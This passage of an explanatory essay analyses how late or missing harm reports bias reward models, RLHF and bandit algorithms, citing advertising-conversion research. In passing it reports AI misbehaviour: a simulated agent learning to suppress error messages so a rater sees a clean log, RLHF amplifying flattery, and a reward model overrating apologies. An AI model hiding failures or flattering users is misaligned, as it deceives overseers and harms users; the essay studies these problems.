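So far, complaints about A and B have arrived at the same speed, but real delays vary by subject. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) notes that people take longer to decide on expensive products than on cheap ones, so an advertising model has to wait longer to learn whether an advert for an expensive product worked. Similarly, a user may notice a rude reply at once, but find out about bad tax advice only when the tax office writes to her.

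Two versions of flattering reply B could be equally appealing and both harm 5% of users, but complaints might take a day on average for the first and 30 days for the second. If every harmed user eventually complains and the observation window is one day, the data will include about 63% of the first version's harms but only about 3% of the second's. Their learned values are then 0.54 and 0.69, although the true value of both is 0.45. If complaints about A also take a day on average, its learned value is 0.57. The company would correctly choose A over the first version, but wrongly choose the second version over A.

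The same pattern appears in advertising data, where the late reports are of good outcomes instead of harm. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares two models that predict which clicks will lead to a conversion, such as a purchase. One was trained on the labels available when three weeks of adverts ended, and the other on the final labels. Given one click that led to a conversion and one that didn't, the model with early labels ranked them correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the model with final labels.

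The researchers then divided the conversions in their test data into five groups by delay. The advantage of the model with final labels grew with the delay. The model with early labels was slightly better on the quickest fifth, perhaps because quick conversions made up an unusually large share of those it had seen. Slow conversions were harder to predict even with perfect labels, but that doesn't explain why the gap widened. A model trained early on harm reports would presumably be good at spotting replies that provoke instant complaints and worst at spotting those that cause trouble later.

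The Taobao users with the highest refund rates also asked for refunds soonest. If more harmful replies also drew faster complaints, the bias would be smaller. With 20% of the complaints about A in, the company would rank the replies correctly once more than 44% of the complaints about B had arrived. Harm that nobody reports is the extreme case of a late complaint. Lancewicki and colleagues represent feedback that never comes as an infinite delay, and in the formula above it has the same effect as a complaint that always misses the deadline.

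### How the error spreads to new replies

To score replies that no user has rated, the reward model must learn which features go with high scores. If it learns from replies like A and B that flattery is worth an extra 0.06, it may add 0.06 to flattering replies on every subject. Suppose that flattering users about stopping their medication harms 20% of them. A reply that does this and has the same early appeal as B would be worth 0.70 − 5 × 0.20 = −0.30, but the reward model could still score it at 0.65.

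Reward models pick up accidental patterns of this sort. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in several models that predict human preferences, including a bias toward flattery, to patterns in their training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The chatbot trained on those scores kept apologising, which earned it more reward, until its training collapsed.

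A reward model can therefore have a small average error on past conversations and still be dangerous to train against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training moves the chatbot towards the replies that score highest, which may be the ones the reward model overrates most. The chatbot may then produce many more of these replies than the past conversations contained.

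### Does training favour slow and unreported harm?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF in which training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(β · learned reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β makes training favour high-reward replies more strongly.

Suppose the chatbot starts by giving A and B equally often, which harms 3% of users. With β = 50 and the early values of 0.59 for A and 0.65 for B, training leads it to give B 95% of the time and harm 4.8% of users. With the true values, it would give B less than 1% of the time and harm about 1% of users. The same amount of training can therefore make the chatbot safer or more harmful, depending on when the company collected the labels.

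Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the original model's replies, the trait is positively correlated with exp(β · learned reward). They apply the theorem to flattery, but it holds for any trait, including how long a harm takes to be discovered. The two versions of B have learned values of 0.54 and 0.69. If they start out equally common and β is 20, the version with slow harm ends up about 20 times as common as the other, although they are equally harmful.

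A harmless reply with the same early appeal would score 0.70, slightly more than both, so training does not reward slow harm over no harm. Slow and unreported harms spread when they come with something that users like immediately, as flattery often does. They can also make up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training removes the kinds that users report quickly.

The conclusion that training favours slow and unreported harm is an inference from the formulas. It would not hold if replies that cause slow harm were less appealing at first, or if the original model hardly ever produced them. Several experiments support parts of the reasoning.

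Shapira and colleagues tested whether training amplifies whatever the reward model overrates. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger set increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where the reward models had favored it, and reduced agreement on the rest. This confirms the direction of the effect for flattery, but the experiment had no delayed reports.

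*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) simulates a case closer to unreported harm. An agent installs software, and a simulated person rates its work from a log. The installation can fail, and the agent can suppress the error messages. It learns to do so if the person isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that unlimited ratings would not fix this, because RLHF favours whatever looks best from what the rater can see. Their theory concerns events hidden from the rater, but a user who rates a chat right after it ends can't see its later consequences either.

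There is also direct evidence of what happens when labels are missing for reasons connected with their content. In practice, silence is often treated as a label. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on whether each reply had received a "love" reaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this labelling on three datasets with known ratings. The simulated users reacted to only some of the replies they liked, and their chance of reacting depended on the true rating. One reward model treated every silence as dislike, while another estimated how likely each silent user was to have been satisfied.

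The first model explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings on the three datasets, and the second explained 31%, 52% and 79%. On the third dataset, which concerns safety, using a larger model did not make up for the bad labels. A 32-billion-parameter version that treated silence as dislike did worse than a corrected version with 8 billion parameters.

The error also affected the chatbot trained with the reward models. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each one and tested it on harmful requests, its safety score on one standard test was 0.84 with the first reward model and 0.93 with the second. In this experiment the simulated users were withholding approval, so the first reward model underrated good replies. Missing harm reports would instead lead a company to overrate bad ones. The formula has the same form in both cases, because a reaction appears only if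 the user has something to report and chooses to report it.

The closest case from a real product is Cursor's coding model, which learned to make invalid tool calls after the company discarded the examples that contained them. Neither that case nor these experiments involved real harm reports that arrived late. A direct test would be to train two chatbots on the same conversations, one with the complaints received within a day and the other with those received within three months. Researchers could then follow random samples of both chatbots' users long enough to compare how much harm each chatbot caused and how long the harm took to appear.

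## What happens when the system chooses its next actions from incomplete reports?

The calculations so far assumed that the company trains on a fixed set of conversations. A deployed system influences which data it gets next, because users can react only to the replies or items it shows them. If early approval makes a harmful reply look good, the system will give that reply more often. Much of the reply's record will then come from recent conversations that users haven't had time to complain about.

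When a system uses a reply more and more often, late complaints can keep the reply looking better than it is. Suppose every harmed user complains, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages one week. If the system gives the reply equally often every week, the share of its harms not yet reported falls towards zero. If its use doubles every week, that share settles at about 41% for as long as the growth continues.

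### Bandits and regret

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a program picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't see the rewards the other arms would have given, so it has to divide its rounds between testing uncertain arms and using the one that looks best.

*Regret* is the expected reward that the program loses by not picking the best arm every time. If the best arm pays 0.80 on average and another pays 0.75, each use of the second arm adds the *gap* between them, Δ = 0.05, to the regret. A program that never learns has *linear regret*, which grows in proportion to T. When feedback arrives without delay, good programs keep regret to roughly the sum of log(T)/Δ over the worse arms.

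In the delayed version, each reward arrives some rounds after the choice that earned it. Most earlier work assumed that the delay might depend on the arm but not on the reward. Lancewicki and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their formal definition of reward-dependent delay, each reward and its delay are drawn together from any joint distribution. Practitioners at the travel site Booking.com also expect this kind of delay. In *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (2022), van den Akker, Weber and colleagues suggest that a user may hesitate longer over a less desirable recommendation.

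Early averages can then be too high for some arms and too low for others. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated the worst case with three arms over 60,000 rounds. Successes from the best arm and failures from the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late, so at first the only feedback was failures from the best arm and successes from the other two.

They tried two standard programs. *Successive elimination* uses all the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another, but here it dropped the best one. The *upper confidence bound* method (UCB) always picks the arm with the highest plausible average. It favoured the worse arms at the start and never made up the loss.

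UCB can also perform poorly when the delay is unrelated to the reward. With a fixed delay of d rounds, it may keep using one promising arm for d rounds before any feedback arrives, then do the same with the next, so with K arms it can lose up to about K · d in total reward. Successive elimination rotates between the arms, so the delays overlap and it loses only about d. A company that moves all its users to whichever reply currently looks best takes the same risk as UCB.

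Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, report some evidence of a misleading early signal in a deployed bandit. A large online marketplace tested about five push notifications. It wanted conversions within 30 days but rewarded its system for a same-day signal. Individual users who gave the signal were more likely to convert, but the notifications with the best same-day results tended to have the worst conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. Widening the window reversed the sign of the correlation. The evidence is weak because there were so few notifications, and Lee and colleagues call the case an anecdote.

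### Treating missing outcomes as both best and worst

Lancewicki and colleagues' own algorithm, *Optimistic-Pessimistic Successive Elimination* (OPSE), uses each remaining arm once, collects any reports that arrive, and computes two averages for every arm instead of guessing the missing outcomes. The pessimistic average counts each missing outcome as 0, and the optimistic one counts it as 1. OPSE then widens the range between these averages on both sides by a margin for sampling error, √(2 log(T)/m), where m is the number of times it has used the arm. It drops any arm whose range lies entirely below another's, then repeats the process with the rest.

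Suppose OPSE has used an arm 100 times and 80 outcomes have arrived, 72 of them good. Using the ordinary average, 72/80 = 0.90, means assuming that the missing 20 resemble the other 80. OPSE's pessimistic average is 72/100 = 0.72, and its optimistic average is 92/100 = 0.92. The final average for these 100 trials must lie between 0.72 and 0.92, whatever the missing outcomes are.

If a second arm has 60 good outcomes out of 95 that have arrived, its range is 0.60 to 0.65. Ignoring sampling error, OPSE can drop that arm. If only 80 outcomes had arrived and 60 were good, the range would be 0.60 to 0.80, and OPSE would have to keep both arms.

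In a run of 10,000 rounds, the margin for sampling error after 100 trials is 0.43 on each side, so OPSE could not yet drop anything. After 5,000 trials the margin is 0.06. The width that comes from missing outcomes, by contrast, shrinks only if a larger share of them arrives.

### How long the program has to wait

Leaving out constant factors, Lancewicki and colleagues prove that OPSE's regret is at most

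Σ log(T)/Δᵢ + log(K) · d(1 − Δmin/4)

The first term is the ordinary regret, with Δᵢ as the gap between arm i and the best arm. The second is the regret added by delay, where Δmin is the smallest gap and d(q) is the number of rounds within which a share q of outcomes arrives. When the program compares two arms and the share of outcomes still missing from each equals a quarter of the gap, the missing outcomes can shift the comparison by up to half the gap. That leaves room to detect the difference despite sampling error. For a gap of 0.10, the program has to wait for 97.5% of the outcomes.

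When delays are independent of rewards, the corresponding bound is the smallest value, over all shares q, of

(1/q) · Σ log(T)/Δᵢ + d(q)

The outcomes that have arrived are then a fair sample, so the program can learn from any share of them. With q = 1/2, the ordinary term doubles, and the delay term is the median delay.

If a chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day and exponentially distributed delays averaging a week, the median delay is about 5 days, or 4,900 conversations. When delays depend on the reward, the system has to wait about 26 days, or 25,800 conversations, for a gap of 0.10. If 3% of the outcomes took a year, the median would hardly change, but the 26-day wait would rise to a year.

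No algorithm could avoid this kind of wait altogether. Lancewicki and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that look the same at first. In both, one arm has an average reward of 0.5, and 80% of the other arm's outcomes arrive immediately, half of them successes and half failures. The remaining 20% arrive late. In the first situation they are all failures, so the second arm's true average is 0.4, and in the second they are all successes, so it is 0.6. Until the late outcomes arrive, the program receives identical data in both situations, so in at least one of them it must use the worse arm about half the time or more.

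For two arms with gap Δ, this argument shows that regret is at least ½ · Δ · d(1 − 2Δ). This bound is lower than OPSE's guarantee because it includes the factor Δ and requires a smaller share of the outcomes. Lancewicki and colleagues suspect that the guarantee could also include the factor Δ.

Some outcomes never arrive, which the model treats as an infinite delay. If outcomes go missing at random and a share p of them still arrives, regret rises only by a factor of about 1/p. If their absence depends on the reward, and more than Δmin/4 of them never arrive, the delay term in OPSE's bound becomes infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* shows that if the hidden share is as large as the gap, two situations with different best arms can produce the same data forever, so every program has linear regret in at least one of them.

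### A thumbs-up is not a final outcome

In this model, each choice has one reward, which is final when it arrives, and the program can count how many rewards are still missing. Harm reports break both assumptions. A complaint may reverse an earlier thumbs-up, and the program can't count the missing reports because contented users never confirm that nothing went wrong. A company using OPSE would have to treat each thumbs-up as unresolved.

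Suppose that 70 of 100 conversations received a thumbs-up and 3 led to complaints. The company scores a conversation 1 if the user came to no harm and 0 otherwise. Only the 3 complaints are final, because any of the other users could still report harm, including those who gave a thumbs-up. The average score could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.97, which gives the algorithm almost no information for choosing its next actions. The company could treat every conversation as settled after 90 days, but it would then count harmed users who never complain as unharmed.

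The two-stage bandit model in *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the real sequence because the program receives an early signal at once and the actual loss after a delay. If each signal has a stable average loss, the program can learn that average from old cases and apply it to new ones before their losses arrive. This reduces the worst-case regret if there are fewer kinds of signal than rounds of delay.

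This approach assumes that the loss depends only on the signal, not on the action that produced it. For a chatbot, a thumbs-up for a flattering reply would therefore predict as much harm as a thumbs-up for a plain one. If 2% of approved plain replies and 8% of approved flattering ones led to harm, and both were equally common, the program would estimate a 5% risk for each and miss the most important difference. The company could distinguish more kinds of signal, such as approval of relationship advice, but would then need more past cases to learn the average harm for each.

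### When "zero" and "not yet" look the same

In bandit research on online sales, a program often cannot distinguish a customer who has clicked and will buy tomorrow from one who has clicked and will never buy. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which an advert whose customers all buy, but only after an infinite delay, produces the same data as one whose customers never buy.

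An earlier paper on the problem, *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, assumed that the distribution of delays was known and was the same for every arm. Manegueu and colleagues assume only that the share of reports still outstanding after m rounds is at most m^(−α). With α = 0.5, for example, at most 10% are outstanding after 100 rounds and 1% after 10,000. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, raises each arm's upper bound to allow for purchases still to come, and reduces the allowance as it uses the arm more.

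Someone has to supply α, because without further assumptions an algorithm cannot always compensate when α is unknown. Slow reports also increase regret. If α is below 0.5, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(1 − α) for any algorithm.

For harm reports, the company would instead have to lower its estimate to allow for complaints still to come. The assumption about α also fails if some harmed users never complain, because the outstanding share then never falls to zero.

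### Learning without reports about the best action

OPSE works poorly when users say nothing about good replies. If the best arm never receives a report, its pessimistic average stays at zero, so OPSE can never use that arm to eliminate a worse one. In simulations for *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, published in November 2026, OPSE did no better than picking arms evenly in any of the 32 conditions where the best arm received no reports or only reports of failure.

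The paper proposes an algorithm called Balanced Historical Optimism (BHO). As in Lancewicki and colleagues' model, a report includes the arm and the reward but not the round they came from. BHO counts every missing outcome as a success and stores the lowest upper bound each arm has had so far. In each round it picks the least-used arm among those whose stored bounds are close to the highest, and it never permanently drops an arm.

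BHO's guarantee depends on how quickly outcomes from the worse arms are reported, and the best arm's outcomes need not be reported at all. BHO counts hidden outcomes as successes, so only hidden failures affect the guarantee. It holds if the share of hidden failures in each worse arm eventually falls below some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that arm's gap. As the fraction approaches 1, the bound on regret grows without limit.

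This suits a company that hears from harmed users but not from satisfied ones. Suppose the company scores only harm, and one reply harms 6% of users and another 2%, a gap of 4 percentage points. BHO's guarantee applies if fewer than 4% of the users who get the worse reply are harmed and never report it, so more than a third of the users it harms must report it. If the worse reply is also more appealing at first and the company gives weight to that appeal, the gap narrows and the required reporting rate rises.

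BHO's caution can increase regret. In the test with four classifiers whose errors arrive 128 rounds late, a UCB program that used the plain average of returned reports had at most about 15% of the regret of even picking over 16,384 rounds, compared with about 40% for BHO. All the errors eventually arrived, and the early confusion was short. Plain averages did worse than even picking when the two best classifiers' correct answers mostly went unreported, with 133% to 168% of its regret over 65,536 rounds, compared with 19% for BHO.

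### When the wait itself is informative

In some applications, the delay is itself the outcome being measured. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a website that wants visitors to stay on a page for as long as possible. If a visitor is still there after ten minutes, the final length of the visit is unknown, but it must be at least ten minutes. Programs that use this partial information can have lower regret than OPSE's general guarantee.

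The saving is larger when a long delay is bad, as when a network sends data along different routes. The result from the fastest route arrives first, so the program can soon stop using the slow ones. When a long delay is good, the program can't tell the two best arms apart until the result from the second-best one arrives. This is the case for time on a page, a common form of implicit feedback.

The results don't carry over directly to complaints. A month without a complaint makes a late complaint less likely, but it doesn't measure how much good the reply did. If few harmed users ever complain, it is also weak evidence that the reply did no harm.

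Real systems also generalise from one action to another, which makes reward-dependent delay more damaging. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies programs that describe each action by n features and estimate the value of each feature. If delays are independent of rewards, the reward lost to delay does not grow with n. If they depend on rewards, the worst-case loss is larger by a factor of about √n, so 100 features make it about ten times as large. A chatbot's reward model uses evidence about one reply to score others in a similar way, although it is not linear.

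### Complaints about versions that are no longer in use

By the time a complaint arrives, the company may have replaced the model that caused it. If Cursor released a new version of its coding model every five hours, a complaint that took a week would arrive about 33 versions later. Cursor says the short cycle helps keep its training data almost entirely *on-policy*, which means that the model it is training also produced the data. Its code-completion model also relies on on-policy data. Cursor explains that its formula for improving that model is valid only for suggestions sampled from the current version, and after an update the company has only samples from the previous one.

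Old reports can still be useful. The standard correction weights each one by the new version's probability of taking the same action, divided by the old version's. If the old version gave the angry draft 40% of the time and the new one gives it 2% of the time, a complaint about it receives a weight of 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. The method works poorly for replies that the old version seldom gave, because a few reports then receive very large weights. It can't be used for replies that the old version never gave, because there are no reports about them to reweight.

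Long replies make the weights unstable. A chatbot writes a reply piece by piece, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If the new version is 1% more likely to choose each of 300 pieces, it is about 20 times as likely to write the whole reply.

A company can avoid some of this difficulty by using the late complaint to correct its reward model. The complaint is evidence about what a certain reply did to a certain kind of user, and that may hold whichever version wrote the reply. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) similarly assumes, in a book recommendation example, that the popularity of books can change while the chance that a person reads a downloaded book stays the same. The assumption is less safe for thumbs-up data, because a thumbs-up may become a worse sign of a good outcome if a new version is more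 flattering.

People's circumstances change too. Van den Akker and colleagues saw Booking.com's users switch to domestic trips during the Covid pandemic, and their open questions for practitioners include how to learn from old data in a changing environment.

Late complaints can also mislead a company that is only comparing versions. Suppose two versions are equally harmful and complaints take a week on average to arrive, with exponential delays. After the new version's first day, only about 7% of the complaints that day's conversations will eventually produce have arrived, so it looks about 15 times safer than an older version whose complaints are all in. If the company instead counts complaints by the day they arrive, it may blame the new version for faults in the old one. To compare them fairly, it needs to log which version wrote each reply and count only complaints that arrived within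 the same length of time after each conversation.

### Which reply caused the complaint?

Once the company has matched a complaint to the right version and conversation, it still has to decide which reply to penalise. The woman in the first section might complain about a conversation of a dozen replies when only the draft and its harsher last line did the damage. BHO can manage without knowing the round because each report still identifies the arm, but a complaint about a whole conversation doesn't identify which reply caused the harm.

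Lancewicki and colleagues cite work by Pike-Burke and colleagues (2018) on a harder version of this bandit problem, in which the program sees only the total reward that arrives in each round, combined from several earlier actions. If the program knows the average delay, it can do about as well as earlier programs did with separate rewards. But the program can choose which arms to use and when, while a chatbot cannot repeat one reply for a hundred turns to measure its effect.

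Recommenders have a similar problem because they show several items at once. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) extends the optimistic and pessimistic estimates to programs that select several arms per round. Its method receives a separate total for each arm, so it doesn't handle a user's complaint about the whole page. Van den Akker and colleagues describe a banner in hotel search results that offers a free taxi or a discount. When somebody books a hotel, it is hard to tell whether the banner or something else on the page persuaded them.

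The simplest rule for chatbots is to penalise every reply equally when a conversation leads to a complaint. Over many conversations, this would have little effect on a harmless greeting, which appears just as often when nobody complains. But a warning such as "Are you sure you want to send this?" appears mainly in heated conversations, which are more likely to end in complaints anyway, so the company might train the chatbot to stop giving warnings. Penalising only the last reply could miss the harmful one, because the last reply may be a polite goodbye.

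A reviewer, human or AI, can instead read the conversation and pick out the mistake. *MemComposer* (2026) gives an example in which an airline's AI agent reviews its own chat with a customer who wants a refund. The agent identifies the turn in which it offered a $100 travel certificate against the airline's rules, and describes what it should have done. The mistake is relatively easy to find because the rules specify when an agent may offer a certificate. No such rule specifies which sentence of a message turned a quarrel into a break, so the reviewer may blame whichever reply looks worst in hindsight.

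In multi-turn training, too, the final result alone can give too little guidance. In one example, *C3* (2026) compares two AI shopping agents given the same request for a black top. The agent trained only on final outcomes stayed with its first candidate and repeatedly chose an option that did not exist. The agent trained with corrected credit for individual steps returned to the search, found another top and bought it. In that task, though, a program can check the purchase against the request as soon as the agent makes it.

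An experiment can show more reliably than a review whether a chatbot's reply contributed to a harm that appears weeks later. The company could choose a point in the conversation, such as when a user asks for a harsher message, and randomly vary how the chatbot replies there. If users who received one version report more harm in follow-up surveys, the company knows that the reply made a difference on average, without tracing any single complaint to a particular reply. It would need a separate comparison for each kind of reply it wanted to test, with enough users in each to detect harms that may affect only a few in a hundred.

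## Can training be corrected for labels that will later change?

A company that can match a late complaint to the right reply can correct that reply's label, but it may already have trained on the old label. Advertising companies have developed and tested several ways to correct training for late purchases.

In the worked examples below, the late event is a harm report instead of a purchase, and h is the chance that a conversation eventually leads to a report. If some harmed users never report the harm, h is lower than the chance of harm.

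### Waiting longer

In 2019, Ktena and colleagues at Twitter compared waiting for late clicks with correcting the training loss for them. They trained models on two days of adverts and tested how well they predicted clicks over the next four hours. They scored each model by its *relative cross entropy*, the percentage by which its prediction error was lower than that of a model that always predicts the average click rate. A model that waited one hour for clicks before labelling an advert scored 8.02, and one that waited nine hours scored 11.21. A third model, which didn't wait but corrected its loss for the clicks still to come, scored 11.47. Most of the improvement therefore came from better labels, and the corrected loss achieved it without the wait.

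Longer waits can also make the model worse, because it falls behind changes in the market. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, tried waits of two minutes to eight hours on purchase data from the advertising company Criteo. A wait of about 15 minutes worked best, though only 35% of the purchases had arrived by then, and waits of more than an hour clearly hurt performance. Their method could use such a short wait because it added the late purchases to the training data when they came in.

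A short wait with no later correction is much riskier. Gu and colleagues measured how often models ranked a click that led to a purchase above one that didn't. On the Criteo data, a model trained on labels that were set after 15 minutes and never corrected got 79.9% of pairs right, while a model they had stopped updating got 80.8%. On data from Taobao, where 55% of purchases arrive within 15 minutes, the uncorrected model beat the outdated one, 64.0% to 60.9%. So when most of the late events are missing, training on fresh data can be worse than not updating the model.

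### Modelling the delay

Silence an hour after a conversation says little about whether the user will complain, but silence a month later says a lot. Olivier Chapelle's method, from *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), builds this into training. If delays are exponential with rate λ, the chance that a user who has been silent for time t will still complain is

h · exp(−λt) / (1 − h + h · exp(−λt))

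With h = 0.2 and an average delay of one week, this chance is 20% right after the conversation, 8.4% after a week and 0.3% after 30 days. The method searches for the values of h and λ that make the reports, their timing and the silences most probable. A recent silence therefore barely lowers the estimate of h, while an old one counts almost as much as a confirmed non-report.

This method can correct an estimate before the late reports arrive. If 10 of 100 users have complained so far, and half of all complaints usually take longer than this to arrive, the corrected estimate is about 20 complaints in total. Its accuracy depends on how well the model captures these delays. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays at Google differ between advertisers, often fit no standard curve and can change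 over time.

The method has had mixed results in tests. Ktena and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to a simple model on Criteo data. With a neural network on Twitter data, it raised relative cross entropy (higher is better) from 7.8 to 12.1, but three other corrections reached about 13.6. When Yang and colleagues updated a neural network every hour, the method ranked 81.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.8% without any correction. They attribute the lower score to the method's difficulty converging during training.

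Gu and colleagues describe a version that doesn't assume any particular curve, for companies that retrain daily or weekly. A single neural network predicts whether a purchase will happen within one, three, five and seven days. A click from four days ago can already train the first two predictions, but it can't train the other two until their windows have passed. Because the predictions share most of the network, recent clicks still improve the seven-day prediction. In a live test at Alibaba, this raised the purchase rate by 6%. A chatbot company could do the same with windows of a day, a week and three months.

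### Adding the report when it arrives

Suppose a company treats harm reports as Twitter treated clicks, training on every example at once and adding a corrected copy later. Let h be 0.2, with 100 conversations. The pipeline first adds 100 examples labelled "no report", and later adds 20 labelled "report". Reports then form 20/120 = 16.7% of the stream instead of 20%. In general, their share b is

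b = h / (1 + h)

and solving for h gives

h = b / (1 − b)

With b = 0.167, this gives 0.167/0.833 = 0.2. The company can therefore train an ordinary model on the distorted stream and convert each prediction afterwards.

It can also correct the distortion during training through *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by its label's true frequency divided by that label's frequency in the stream. Reports get a weight of 0.2/0.167 = 1.2, and non-reports get 0.8/0.833 = 0.96. The 20 reports then count as 24 examples and the 100 non-reports as 96, so reports make up 20% of the total. In general, the weights are 1 + h for reports and (1 − h)(1 + h) for non-reports. The company doesn't know h in advance, so it uses the model's current prediction. Ktena and colleagues prove that training still moves each prediction towards the correct value.

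They also tried undoing wrong labels more directly. When a click arrived, the pipeline reversed the update that the false "not clicked" label had caused, then trained on the correct label. This did as well as the other two corrections on recorded data, but in a live test the model became unstable after two days.

The other two ran for a week, each on 1% of Twitter's traffic. They earned about 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than a model with no correction. That is a very large gain, but the comparison model was weak because it gave every false label full weight. The test also ignored limits on advertisers' budgets.

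### Combining a short wait with weights

Yang and colleagues extended the weights to pipelines that wait for a while before labelling. Let d be the share of reports that arrive after the observation window closes. Each conversation adds one example when the window closes, and a second if a late report arrives, so the average number of examples per conversation is 1 + hd. Every report appears exactly once as a report, whether on time or late, which makes h of these examples reports. The remaining 1 − h + hd say "no report", including hd that are wrong. Dividing the true share of each label by its share in the stream gives the weights:

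weight for reports = h ÷ [h / (1 + hd)] = 1 + hd

weight for non-reports = (1 − h) ÷ [(1 − h + hd) / (1 + hd)] = (1 − h)(1 + hd) / (1 − h + hd)

With h = 0.2 and d = 0.5, 100 conversations produce 10 reports on time, 90 examples labelled "no report" and 10 late reports. Reports are therefore 20 of the 110 examples, or 18.2%. The weights are 1.1 for reports and 0.8 × 1.1/0.9 = 0.978 for non-reports. The weighted counts are 22 and 88, so the weighted share of reports is 22/110, or 20%, matching h. The formulas reduce to Twitter's if the pipeline doesn't wait at all (d = 1), and both weights are 1 if every report arrives on time (d = 0).

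To estimate the weights, Yang and colleagues train two extra models on older data with settled labels. One predicts whether an example will turn out to be a late purchase, and the other predicts whether a silent customer will never buy. Errors in the second model bias the result. In the example above, 80 of the 90 silent users will never report harm. If the second model predicted that all 90 never would, the main model would predict 18.2% instead of 20%. A longer wait limits this bias because it leaves fewer wrong labels.

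On Criteo data, the method closed 36% of the gap in ranking accuracy between an uncorrected model and one that had the final labels from the start. On Taobao data, it closed 50%. In a live test on Taobao, it produced 0.7% more purchases per click than the best earlier method.

These weights are correct on average, but only once late reports have started to arrive. When the company introduces a new reply, the stream at first contains only the 10 prompt reports and the 90 non-reports. After weighting, they count as 11 and 88, so the estimated reporting risk is 11% instead of 20%. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem at the start of a sale, when clicks surge and most of the purchases come later.

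The company could instead give early reports extra weight to stand in for the late ones. If half of all reports are late, each early report would count double and each example with no report yet would count as 0.89. The totals would be 20 and 80, which are correct from the first day. A 2020 method by Yasui and colleagues works roughly this way and never adds the late events to the training data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method did worse than no correction on both datasets.

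The weighting method is also very sensitive to mistakes about the delay. Suppose the company assumes half of the reports are late, but for a new kind of reply the true figure is 90%. Only 2 of the 20 reports arrive on time, and the doubled weights give an estimate of 4.4%, however long the company waits. The method that adds late reports starts even lower, at 2.2%, but largely recovers, reaching 18.7% once all the reports have arrived.

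When late reports are added to the training data, a conversation that leads to one appears twice while others appear once, so subjects with many late complaints are overrepresented. For purchase prediction, Gu and colleagues correct this imbalance by also adding a second copy of the other examples, after a deadline by which any purchase should have happened. On Criteo data, this raised ranking accuracy from 83.7% to 83.9%, compared with at most 84.3% for perfect labels. The company has to store every example until the deadline, but three days proved long enough. With harm reports, the second copy would again label as harmless every conversation whose user complains after the deadline or never complains.

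### When a refund reverses a purchase

In all of these methods, a label changes once, from no purchase to purchase. A refund then reverses a purchase that had looked like a success, which makes it a closer match for a harm report that follows a thumbs-up. Luo and colleagues built their Taobao dataset, called CASCADE, to study this sequence. It records the times of clicks, purchases and refunds, along with 22 features such as the buyer's age group and the item's brand. Their method, TESLA, predicts *net conversion*, the chance that a click leads to a purchase that the buyer keeps:

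net conversion = purchase rate × (1 − refund rate)

If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and buyers return 30% of what they buy, net conversion is 7%. Late purchases make the early figure too low, and late refunds make it too high. Before any refunds arrive, the measured rate is 5% when half of the purchases have been recorded and 10% when all of them have. At some point in between, it is exactly 7%. A company that checked its average at that moment would wrongly conclude that its labels were correct, even though every refund was still missing.

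Luo and colleagues' model that predicted kept purchases directly gave rates 24% above the observed rate on average, compared with 4% for a method that predicted purchases and refunds separately. The two ranked clicks almost equally well, with 75.1% and 75.3% of pairs in the correct order, so a company that checked only rankings would have missed the direct model's overestimate.

The direct model gives the same label to people who never bought an item and people who returned it, although those who returned it probably looked like keen buyers until the refund. Luo and colleagues think the direct model learns too much from signs of keenness. Separate models can learn that some features predict both a purchase and a refund.

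TESLA therefore handles the two stages separately. After each of its two 15-minute waits, the pipeline adds late events as they happen. It applies Yang and colleagues' weights twice, with h as the chance of a purchase for clicks and the chance of a refund for purchases. The two predictions share part of a neural network because refunds are scarce and some of what predicts purchases also helps predict refunds.

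TESLA also trains the model to score purchases above clicks that led to nothing, and refunded purchases above those that buyers kept. For this goal, it gives more weight to events that happened quickly, on the grounds that a quick purchase is a clearer sign of what the buyer wanted. It mostly compares purchases with clicks that have a low predicted chance of leading to one, since a purchase is less likely to follow these clicks later.

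The researchers replayed the recorded data in 15-minute segments, training each model on one segment and testing it on the next:

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly for net conversion |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 73.5% |
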